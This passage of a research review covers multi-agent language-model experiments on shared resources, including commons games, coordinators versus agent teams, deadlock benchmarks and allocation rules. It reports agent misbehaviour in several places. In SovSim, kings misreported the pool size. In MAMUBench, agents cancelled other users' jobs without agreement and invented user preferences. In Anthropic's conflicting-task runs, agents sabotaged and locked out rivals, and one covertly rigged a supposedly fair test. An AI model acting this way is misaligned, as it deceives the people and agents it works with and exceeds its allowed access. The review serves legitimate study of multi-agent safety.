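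This rule would also have kept the reserve gap at zero when demand was 0.8 or 1.0 times peak regrowth, because the reserve could then supply everything the agents lacked. Success at those demand levels shows that the agents did not waste energy, but it does not show that they were managing the reserve. The other two models depleted the reserve less than the rule would have, so their agents must have held back or contributed something.

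### How far the instructions explain the depletion

The researchers told the agents to protect their own supply by limiting both purchases from the grid and the demand they switched off. They never told the agents to preserve the reserve. An agent that applied these instructions to one night at a time would request its whole shortfall, as it would under the simple rule.

But the instructions also told agents to maintain the supply throughout the run, and warned that heavy drawing would reduce future capacity for everyone. An agent that believed this warning had a selfish reason to save energy. Gemini's result with more reasoning confirms that the instructions did not make severe depletion inevitable.

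The description of the reserve may have been a bigger obstacle. Agents read that more energy flowed in when the reserve had room and none when it was full. This is true of the upper half of the logistic curve but leaves out the lower half, where regrowth falls as the reserve empties. An agent could reasonably infer that an emptier reserve would refill faster. It saw only the current day's inflow and had no record of earlier rounds, so it could not notice inflow declining.

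The planner, by contrast, used the exact equations. Its success proves that a well-informed group could have avoided the depletion, but not that these agents knew enough to do so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list partial understanding of regrowth, limited planning and failure to coordinate among the possible causes. Because they tested only one set of instructions, they cannot separate these causes. Explaining the full regrowth rule to some agents and asking others to preserve the reserve would help separate them.

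### Groups of up to 256 agents

In a group of four, each agent can noticeably affect the stock. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by having language models write strategies in advance instead of making every decision. A model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program that could respond to events in the game. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that served the group, and half asked for a selfish one.

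Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, one of which involved a renewable stock. In each of that game's 20 rounds, each agent took either a full share of the stock or half a share. If everyone took half a share, the stock regrew completely. If everyone took a full share, nothing was left and the game was effectively over.

The researchers scored a group's total earnings from 0%, the worst possible result, to 100%, the best. Groups of Claude or GPT agents with only group-minded strategies did well at every size from four to 256. Gemini groups with such strategies did well with four agents but scored only about 50% with 64, so prompting agents to cooperate did not guarantee a good result for the group.

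Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy others with higher earnings. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on group size:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Users with a group-minded attitude** | 56% | 19% |
| **Total earnings on the 0–100% scale** | 91% | 15% |

The arithmetic of the game helps explain this difference. If the stock is full and one agent takes a full share while everyone else takes half, that agent doubles its income for the round. Its extra take shrinks the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. A greedy agent in the larger group therefore sees little effect from its own greed. Willis and colleagues add that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whom other users then copy because of their high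 earnings.

The simulation assumes that users can see how much others earn and switch freely, so it shows a pressure on users to switch but does not predict how quickly they would. The copying experiment also used groups of no more than 64, while the tests without copying included groups of 256.

### When one agent has more power

In all these experiments, every agent had the same rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, changed this in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled after each of 12 rounds, up to its original size, and collapsed if less than $12 remained. The agents could not send each other messages. They played under four sets of rules:

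- With equal power, all four agents chose at the same time, and each could take up to $30.
- A boss chose last, after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same $30 limit.
- A king also chose last and could take everything that remained.
- In the fourth version, the king also announced the size of the pool to the others, who could not check it.

An agent's payoff in each round was one-third of what it took plus one-quarter of what everyone left in the pool. Taking another $3 earned an agent 1 point but lowered every agent's payoff, including its own, by 0.75 points. The taker's net gain was 0.25 points, much less than an agent gains by catching extra fish in GovSim.

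Borah ran each of 11 models five times under each set of rules. The average survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king that could misreport the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models. Each figure in it comes from only five runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King that can misreport |
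|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The word "king" might have prompted models to play a greedy ruler. Borah tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by replacing the titles with neutral labels, and the results barely changed. In these two models, at least, the behaviour seems to come from the king's power rather than the title.

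Kings that could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models. Most understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king. But GPT-4o and o3 account for 83 of these rounds because their pools lasted longer, so the total is weaker evidence about the other models.

### Telling agents how they relate to each other

Designers set agents' power through the rules, but they can change how agents regard each other through the prompt alone. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this with teams of three and five agents in GovSim's fishing version, in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the rules and the discussion procedure the same, but described the agents' relationships as positive or negative in one of three respects: how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's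 statements, or how readily they followed each other's proposals.

The teams of three ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, which gave 12 combinations of model and type of relationship. In ten of them, teams with only positive relationships managed the lake clearly better than teams with only negative ones. In the other two, both with Qwen3-32B, the results did not show which teams did better.

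The benefit of describing agents as friends, compared with saying nothing about their relationships, depended on the model, so it is not always the better choice for designers. Among five-agent teams, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama 3.3 70B improved considerably in several set-ups, and the other two models improved in some and got worse in others. Even describing every relationship as neutral gave different results from saying nothing.

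Positive relationships can also do harm in other tasks, because the readiness to agree that helps agents settle on a fishing limit can lead them to accept a wrong answer. When Shen and colleagues had agents debate factual questions, describing their relationships as positive usually lowered accuracy compared with giving no description.

### Whether more capable models do better

In the fishing experiments of 2024 and 2025, stronger models usually did better. But the same model can succeed or fail depending on the set-up, as GPT-4o-mini's results show:

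| Set-up | How long GPT-4o-mini groups lasted, out of 12 periods |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 1 |
| Fishing, with the sustainable limit in the prompt | 12 |
| Removing trash from a shared house | 12 |
| SovSim with equal power | 12 |
| SovSim with a king | 1 |

Only one sentence of the prompt changed in the first two rows, so they isolate its effect. Changing that sentence helped GPT-4o-mini as much as replacing the model with GPT-4o. The third row changes the story, and the last two change the payoffs and rules, so a group's survival time in one experiment does not measure its model's general willingness to cooperate.

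Newer models were not reliably better when the rules stayed fixed. In SovSim, GPT-4o groups with a king lasted all 12 rounds in every run, while GPT-5 groups with a king lasted fewer than four on average. In the energy study, more reasoning greatly reduced depletion for only one of the three models.

Knowing the right amount to take is not enough either. Borah gave six models separate questions about the game, and GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable amount every time. But as king, it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. In GovSim, though, scores on similar questions closely predicted how long groups survived. One likely reason is that all GovSim agents had equal power, whereas a king can empty the pool however well the others understand the game.

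The experiments from 2026 used mostly small or older models, so how the most capable ones would manage a shared stock remains largely untested.

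## Separate agents for users who share a limited resource

The agents in the fishing and energy experiments all had the same task. Real users' requests differ in importance, so agents that share a resource also have to work out whose request matters most. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tested whether separate agents can do this as well as one agent that acts for everyone. Two of the three authors did the work as Anthropic fellows, and the third works at the company.

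A coordinator, a silent team and a communicating team each received the same requests. Each team had one agent per user, and only the communicating team's agents could message each other.

The 77 scenarios cover four environments. The users' requests compete but allow compromise, unlike the incompatible tasks that can lead agents to sabotage each other.

| Environment | Scenarios | What the users share | Score |
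|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 25 | Tokens for overnight jobs | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible plan |
| Software release | 3 | One or two test machines | Value of the code changes released in time, as a share of the best possible plan |
| Clinic | 24 | A full calendar | Share of urgent patients booked by their deadline, with any displaced patient rebooked |
| Group orders and bookings | 25 | A food order, restaurant table or trip | Share of runs in which the final order or booking respects one user's special request |

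The researchers plan to publish all the scenarios except the three software-release ones as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They tested up to five models in each environment: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Qwen3.8-max.

### The computing budget

One scenario is the earlier example of four researchers whose jobs need far more than their budget of 100 million tokens.

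| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user says about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent tests | 72 million | Executives need the results for a launch decision on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for the final version of a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | The agent can drop as many as it needs to |
| Rosa | 2 stages, the second of which needs the first | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

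The agents see these descriptions, but not the numbers the researchers use for scoring. Each of Nadia's and Omar's jobs has a basic value of 0.4 points, and each of Rosa's stages has 12. Viktor's first finished experiment earns 2.6 points, the second 2.0, and so on down to 0.15 for the tenth. The researchers multiply these values by a weight for each user's priority, then divide the total for the finished jobs by the total for the best plan that fits the limits.

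Running all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would take 99 million tokens, which fits within the budget. But all the jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop the others. At their planned speed, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute, which would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Nearly all of them need 15 hours, so if no agent intervened, few or none would finish that night.

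*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual worry about a shared computing credit, which is a social dilemma in which every agent uses it freely. Agents can also waste the credit by doing nothing.

With Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64% of the best possible value across the scenarios, the communicating team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. A single agent that ran the same jobs for one user also beat the teams of 8 and 16, so the amount of work doesn't explain the teams' low scores.

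With the original point values, the coordinator beat the communicating team in all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5 and in 18 to 22 of 25 with each of the other models. Those values are somewhat arbitrary, so Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. This hardly changed how often the coordinator won, though the size of its lead could still depend on the values.

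The share of agents that ever tried to act fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 but rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4, with GPT-5.6-sol, whose larger teams still left many more users' jobs unattended. Across all the runs, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. These are only correlations, and the different team sizes also used different scenarios.

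The cluster let any agent cancel any job and recorded who did it. On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without getting agreement from those users' agents or telling them. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because stopping the jobs freed tokens for more valuable work. The researchers used Sonnet 5 to judge whether the agents had agreed, and did not check its judgements against people's.

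### The software release

In this environment, four agents each have to fix a faulty code change and get it into a release before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing, and the only test machine is available for 105. One change closes a security hole that the company will announce the next morning, and two customers are waiting for another so they can launch on Monday. The best plan drops the least urgent change, which corrects examples in the documentation, and releases the other three.

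On average, communicating teams released 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. The teams released the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of the pairs of changes they released, compared with 50% for a random order and at least 97% for the coordinators. The release queue was first come, first served, so a less valuable change could go ahead of a more valuable one if it was ready sooner.

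### The clinic

In the clinic, each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 members. The calendar is full, so an agent that books an urgent patient has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the patient who held it.

Every medical problem appears in two versions, one in which the patient gives all the important facts in a single call and one in which the facts are scattered over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls at 8:00 to postpone next week's blood test. At 9:16 his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that her father started an antibiotic last night. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so the two calls together show that he is an urgent patient.

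| Model | Coordinator, complete facts | Communicating team, complete facts | Coordinator, scattered facts | Communicating team, scattered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

Scattering the facts greatly widened the gap between coordinator and team for Sonnet 5 and both GPT models. It had little effect on the gap for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, so those teams must have had another problem.

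When Opus 5's agents missed a patient, they often had the facts they needed. In the scattered version, which resembles a hidden profile, some agent had all the facts about a missed patient by the end of the run in 80% of cases. In 57%, the agent handling the patient already had them when it last acted, but it usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With Sonnet 5, a single agent had all the facts in only 47% of cases, so poor information sharing played a larger part.

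Most teams did no better when their agents could send messages. On the runs that both completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded with 81.0% of patients and its communicating team with 69.5%. The silent agents could still share information through the calendar and the shared patient notes. For example, the agent that took the daughter's call could write the antibiotic on her father's record.

The rules of the simulation may explain why messages hurt results. Sending one ended an agent's turn, whereas notes and bookings were visible to everyone at once. An agent that messaged a colleague could therefore lose time while its patient had no appointment. Paliskara and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and messages did not hurt every model's results. GPT-5.6-terra's communicating team did about three percentage points better than its silent one, though the software shut off many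 of the silent agents after they stopped responding.

The coordinator's advantage may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the scenarios. During development, they kept clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed with 80% of patients, but they did not require that a team of agents could do the same.

### Group orders and bookings

In the last environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 users ask their agents to arrange a shared order or booking. One user in each group has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has celiac disease, but according to his notes, two gluten-free sides are enough for him, so the group should not spend its budget on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes. A dinner that follows his wishes costs $91.90, so the others can afford the main courses they want only if his agent's message reaches the group.

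The Opus 5 coordinator respected the special request in 88% of runs, while the communicating Opus 5 team did so in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely respected the request. This score covers only one user's request, so it doesn't measure how satisfied the whole group was.

Across four models, another agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended with an order or booking. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. An agent received messages only at the start of its next turn unless it looked up the conversation itself, so it could place the order before seeing the request. Teams respected the request in 56% to 68% of runs when the agent had it in context, and in 19% to 36% when it did not.

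The agents also often undid each other's work. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, an agent made at least one change that violated the special request, such as removing the dish a user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such changes.

Agents also made claims about users that their information did not support, such as an invented preference. This happened in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. Opus 5 judged these claims, again without a comparison with human judges. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that the changes or the unsupported claims caused the teams' low scores.

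### What each remedy fixed

In the computing environment, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version improved on the team without a lead, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

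The instructions may have mattered more than being the lead. Every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also removed 227 of Sonnet 5's 500 runs with the most successful kind of lead.

In the hardest software-release scenario, a lead agent with no guidance made the results worse. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order helped no more than repeating the run, because the lead could also act before reading its messages.

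**A priority order.** Paliskara and colleagues gave teams different instructions in the hardest software-release scenario. The table shows the scores as percentages of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team without changes | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team told to agree on an order by value | 81 | 58 |
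| Team told the release manager's priority order | 97 | 67 |
| Team told the order and to drop the last change | 83 | 95 |
| Team and lead told the order | 45 | 67 |
| Team and lead told the order, and lead drops the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

Knowing the order of importance was enough for Opus 5 agents to do well, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to give up the least important change. Knowing the order doesn't free the test machine if the owner of that change keeps using it. The four rows in which the team knew the order had only four or five runs each, so the smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

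**Procedural instructions.** In the clinic, the best set of instructions told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on what other callers said about a patient, and to book the patient before doing anything else. With these instructions, communicating teams' success rate across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Without them, the coordinators reached 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively.

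The models needed different parts of the advice. The researchers tried three sets of advice with Opus 5, all of which included the rule about same-day bookings, and they worked about equally well. Sonnet 5 also benefited from a rule about acting on other callers' information. Its success rate was 91.8% with that rule and 82.9% when the researchers replaced it with a rule against searching the calendar repeatedly.

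Instructions helped less with group orders. House rules required the agents to wait until everyone had something in the order and to get permission before changing another user's items. Agents respected the special request 58% of the time with Opus 5, up from 44%, and 61% with Sonnet 5, up from 37%. Both rates were well below those with coordinators. Agents still made more than 90% of the harmful changes to other users' items before the affected user's agent had sent any message.

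A program can refuse to place a group order while the agent placing it has unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues tested this by repeating runs in which a team had failed to respect the request.

| Rerun of failed team runs | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
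| The same, with notes on each item and approval from every user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Nearly half of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when repeated without any changes (first row), which shows how much chance matters. Compared with this baseline, the check on messages raised the success rate by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The researchers did not repeat the successful runs with the check, so it is unclear whether it ever causes new failures, for example by delaying an order past its deadline.

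### How fair the comparison with the coordinator is

The remedies show that teams do not have to perform badly. They do not show that an improved team is better than a coordinator, because the coordinators never received the clinic instructions or the release manager's order. A fair test would give teams and coordinators the same guidance.

The original comparison has the opposite problem, because a coordinator has all the requests from the start while a team has to exchange them first. The gap therefore reflects both divided information and the use of several agents. The clinic partly separates these two effects. When patients gave all the facts in one call, the gap was below five percentage points for three of the five models.

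The coordinators did not win by using more computing power. Running each MAMUBench scenario once with an Opus 5 communicating team takes about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used by all the arrangements together, which is more than all the others combined. The researchers did not request extended reasoning from the Claude models, so these models might do better with it in either arrangement.

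The users were also simulated. Most of their messages were scripted, and a language model wrote some replies. They could not complain about a result or switch to another agent, and they described their needs honestly. Rosa, for instance, volunteered that Friday would be fine. If a coordinator ranks requests by what users say about them, a real user has a reason to withhold that kind of information or to call a routine job urgent. If users did this, the coordinator would still see every request but would no longer know which mattered most.

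### Group value and even shares

The most valuable plan can leave some users with nothing. One common measure of how evenly people share a resource is the Jain index, from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984). If *n* users get results *x₁* to *xₙ*, the index is

*J* = (*x₁* + … + *xₙ*)² ÷ [*n* × (*x₁*² + … + *xₙ*²)]

The index is 1 when all the users get the same result. It is *k*/*n* when *k* of the *n* users get the same result and the rest get nothing, so with four users it can't fall below 0.25.

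Under the plan that runs all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, Nadia gets 100% of the value she could have had. Viktor gets 82%, because his first experiments are worth the most, and Omar and Rosa get nothing. The index is 1.815² ÷ (4 × 1.664), or 0.49. If all four users got only 10%, the index would be 1, its maximum, because it measures how evenly value is shared, not how much there is. A high index therefore indicates a good result only if the total value is also high.

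The index also depends on whether it compares users or groups. In the example of nine agents and one machine, the 15-point plan runs all the jobs from groups A and B, and the 12-point plan runs two jobs from each group. Both plans serve six of the nine users, so both have an index of 0.67 when users are compared. When groups are compared, the 15-point plan still has an index of 0.67, but the 12-point plan has an index of 1.

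Paliskara and colleagues used the index in the ten computing scenarios with four users and found that Opus 5 distributed results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. They did not report it for teams with a lead, although the leads' instructions against equal shares could well have lowered the score.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that language models often put efficiency before equality when they allocate resources over a long period. It also warns that agents acting for users with more resources could keep taking most of the available appointments. A score that measures total value would not reveal this if those users' requests were also worth more points.

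### Privacy and loyalty to one user

A coordinator has to decide how much each user matters. Yang and colleagues write its task as choosing, from the actions that the rules allow, the one that maximises

*w₁U₁* + *w₂U₂* + … + *w_NU_N*

Here *Uᵢ* measures how well an action serves user *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight that somebody outside the model assigns to that user. An agent loyal to one user puts all the weight on that user, so no choice of weights can make a single coordinator fully loyal to two users who want the same place.

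The nine-agent example shows who would want a coordinator. Suppose that without one, all nine users submit their jobs and the machine picks six at random. The table compares each group's expected points under this random selection with its points under a coordinator that maximises total value.

| | Random choice | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Group B | 4 | 6 | +2 |
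| Group C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **+3** |

Group C's users would be right to refuse this coordinator, even though it raises the total. Groups A and B gain enough to compensate group C, but a coordinator that only chooses jobs cannot transfer any of that gain. If all nine users work for one laboratory, it may accept group C's loss for the sake of the higher total, but if the users are independent, group C has no reason to accept it.

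Privacy is another reason to refuse. In the dinner scenario, the coordinator could read the health notes of all four colleagues, including Darius's diagnosis. In a team, only his own agent could open his notes, and it could tell the other agents which dishes he wanted without explaining why. Yang and colleagues found that coordinators violated users' privacy more often as conversations went on.

*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a central agent that keeps each user's private context separate from the information that everyone can see. This can protect users from each other, but they still have to trust the system that holds all their data. Users who work for competing companies may not be willing to do that.

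A team with a lead could be a compromise, because each user keeps a separate agent and can decide what that agent tells the lead. The lead needs to know how many tokens Nadia's tests require and what happens if they don't finish, but not what the tests contain. Her agent can also argue for her jobs and tell her what the lead cut. But in the versions where the lead alone could change jobs, her agent could only argue for them.

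## Conflicting actions and rules for allocating the resource

Agents can get in each other's way even when there is enough capacity for all. Sometimes each agent holds something that another needs, so none can continue. In other cases, agents undo each other's work because each interprets the others' actions as interference. Clear rules about who may use a resource, and when, prevent many of these conflicts, but under most rules, users with separate goals can still cheat.

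### Deadlock with two agents and two locks

Suppose two agents each need a test machine and a database at the same time. Each resource has a lock, which gives one agent exclusive use until that agent releases it.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks the machine | Locks the database |
| 2 | Waits for the database | Waits for the machine |
| 3 | Still waiting | Still waiting |

This is a deadlock, and it can happen whether the agents share a goal or serve different users. Neither agent asked for more than it needed, and both could have finished if they had gone one after the other.

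Agents can avoid this deadlock by acquiring locks in a fixed order. If every agent has to lock the machine before the database, agent 2 waits for the machine without holding anything, so the database is free when agent 1 needs it. The same rule works for any number of agents and locks if the locks are numbered and every agent takes them in ascending order. The agent holding the highest-numbered lock in use can only be waiting for a lock with a higher number, and nobody holds one of those, so at least one agent can always continue.

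The rule needs no messages, but agents must know early what they will need. An agent that holds lock 5 and then discovers that it also needs lock 2 has to release lock 5 and start again.

### Five agents at a round table

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the best-known version of the problem in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

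In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put five copies of a language model in the philosophers' seats. Their instructions gave the agents a common goal of avoiding deadlock, maximising the group's meals and sharing them fairly. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held or wait. A run counted as a deadlock if the agents held all five forks at the end of a step and nobody had two, or if time ran out before every agent had eaten enough.

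| Model | Deadlocks, all acting at once | Deadlocks, acting in turn | Meals per step, all acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, although the gap for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Identical agents tend to reach for the same side, and random choices break that pattern. Three of the models still produced more meals than the random agents, so the deadlock rate alone understates how well they did. Even when they acted in turn, Claude's agents often waited for each other until time ran out.

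Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that all acted at once.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
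| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.73 |

The last rule works because some neighbours reach for the same fork first. The one that fails to get it holds nothing, so the agents can never all hold one fork at once. This rule produced the most meals but distributed them least evenly, probably because the lower-numbered agent won every tie. A single round of messages lets agents announce their plans but not settle who will give way. Three rounds let them settle this but require four to five times as many calls to the model.

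Larger groups also deadlocked less often. With ten Gemini agents, the rate fell from 90% to 10%. Deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which gets less likely as the circle grows. If each agent first reaches left or right by coin flip, they all choose the same side 6% of the time in a group of five and 0.2% in a group of ten.

Each remedy that brought the rate down to 0% was tested in only 20 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 16%. It is also unclear how well the remedies would work with other models.

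Agents can avoid deadlock without getting anything done. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models as agents that acted one at a time, in random order, for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its agents ate no meals. They still scored 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the score gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals.

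### Outdated information

Agents can also spoil a result without blocking each other. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two agents worked on the same running services. Agent A had to find and repair every service that ran a faulty version, while agent B had to copy one of the faulty services for a test release. Agent A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and agent B made the copy before agent A had repaired the original. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have run the right version.

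A common precaution is to give each agent its own files. Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game and found that those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Separate files would not have helped in the case that Lyu and colleagues recorded, because the two agents were already changing different things and the mistake came from what agent B had read.

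*Position* (2026) argues that many failures in teams of agents have this cause, since a language model can spend a long time reasoning between reading a file and changing it. Databases have the same problem, but the standard solutions were designed for tasks that last milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues tested two of them on ten sets of tasks with frequent conflicts. When agents locked everything they read or changed, they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than agents working one after another. When agents worked without locks and started over if something they had read had changed, they were slower than agents working one after another and used 83% more tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

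Lyu and colleagues propose a system that sets the order in which the agents' work should count, then lets them all work at once. If one agent changes something that another has relied on, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. The system can also reverse changes that happened in the wrong order. Agents finished 1.4 times as fast as they would have working one after another, but used 15% more tokens. The method relies on the agents' judgement, which was wrong about a notification in 5% of trials with one inexpensive model. It also works only for actions that can be reversed, which excludes sending an email, for example.

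### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Better timing can't help when the agents' instructions contradict each other. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server. Each agent had to use a different programming language, so only one could succeed. The agents ran on the same model and did not know about each other at first. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

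Whichever model they ran on, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive and sometimes covert. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In other runs, agents gave up and left the backend to a rival.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intentions. In many of these runs, they apologised to each other in notes, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. Asking a human was sensible because the instructions had caused the conflict, and only the people who gave them could say which language they wanted.

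Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and made peace. More capable agents could lock out their rivals faster, so Anthropic does not consider capability a substitute for a willingness to cooperate.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing the speed of the three versions, and the losers gave up their tasks. This ended the conflict but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled, and no human had chosen which ones. The agent using the language Rust also looked for a test that would seem fair to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be too obvious about it.

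A reader who shared Anthropic's results on the forum LessWrong could not tell whether this cooperation had emerged by itself or the company had trained the model for it. The experiment also paired agents only with copies of themselves, so it does not show how Mythos 5 would deal with an agent that refused a truce.

### Seven allocation rules

Agents can avoid many conflicts if they know in advance how the resource will be allocated. The table compares seven common rules. The last column matters mostly when agents have different users, since agents with a common goal have little reason to cheat.

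| Rule | Information it needs | What it optimises | How users can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Arrival times | Keeping the resource busy at little administrative cost | Submit early, reserve places just in case, or send many requests |
| Rate limit | Each agent's identity and recent requests | Protection against overload | Spread requests over several copies |
| Quota | A list of users and their shares | A guaranteed minimum for each user | Register extra users, or waste a share to avoid losing it |
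| Priority order | A ranking of the jobs | Finishing the most important jobs | Exaggerate a job's urgency |
| Second-price auction | A bid from each user | Total value, measured by willingness to pay | Agree with rivals to bid low |
| Bargaining | Each side's own preferences and the result if talks fail | A result that both sides prefer to no agreement | Bluff, or hold out until the deadline |
| Arbitration | Both sides' claims and evidence | Whatever the arbitrator considers best | Exaggerate claims or withhold evidence |

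These rules can work together. A rate limit, for example, can keep a queue usable while another rule decides whose job runs. Anthropic's agents flooded a queue with 30 requests a second, and a limit of one request a minute would have cut that traffic by a factor of 1,800.

*HiveMind* (2026) borrows several rules from operating systems, which share one computer among many programs. One is admission control, a limit on how many agents may work at the same time. A coding agent can use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens in a session, and it typically can't recover if a call to its model fails halfway through. Making an agent wait at the start therefore wastes much less than cutting it off later.

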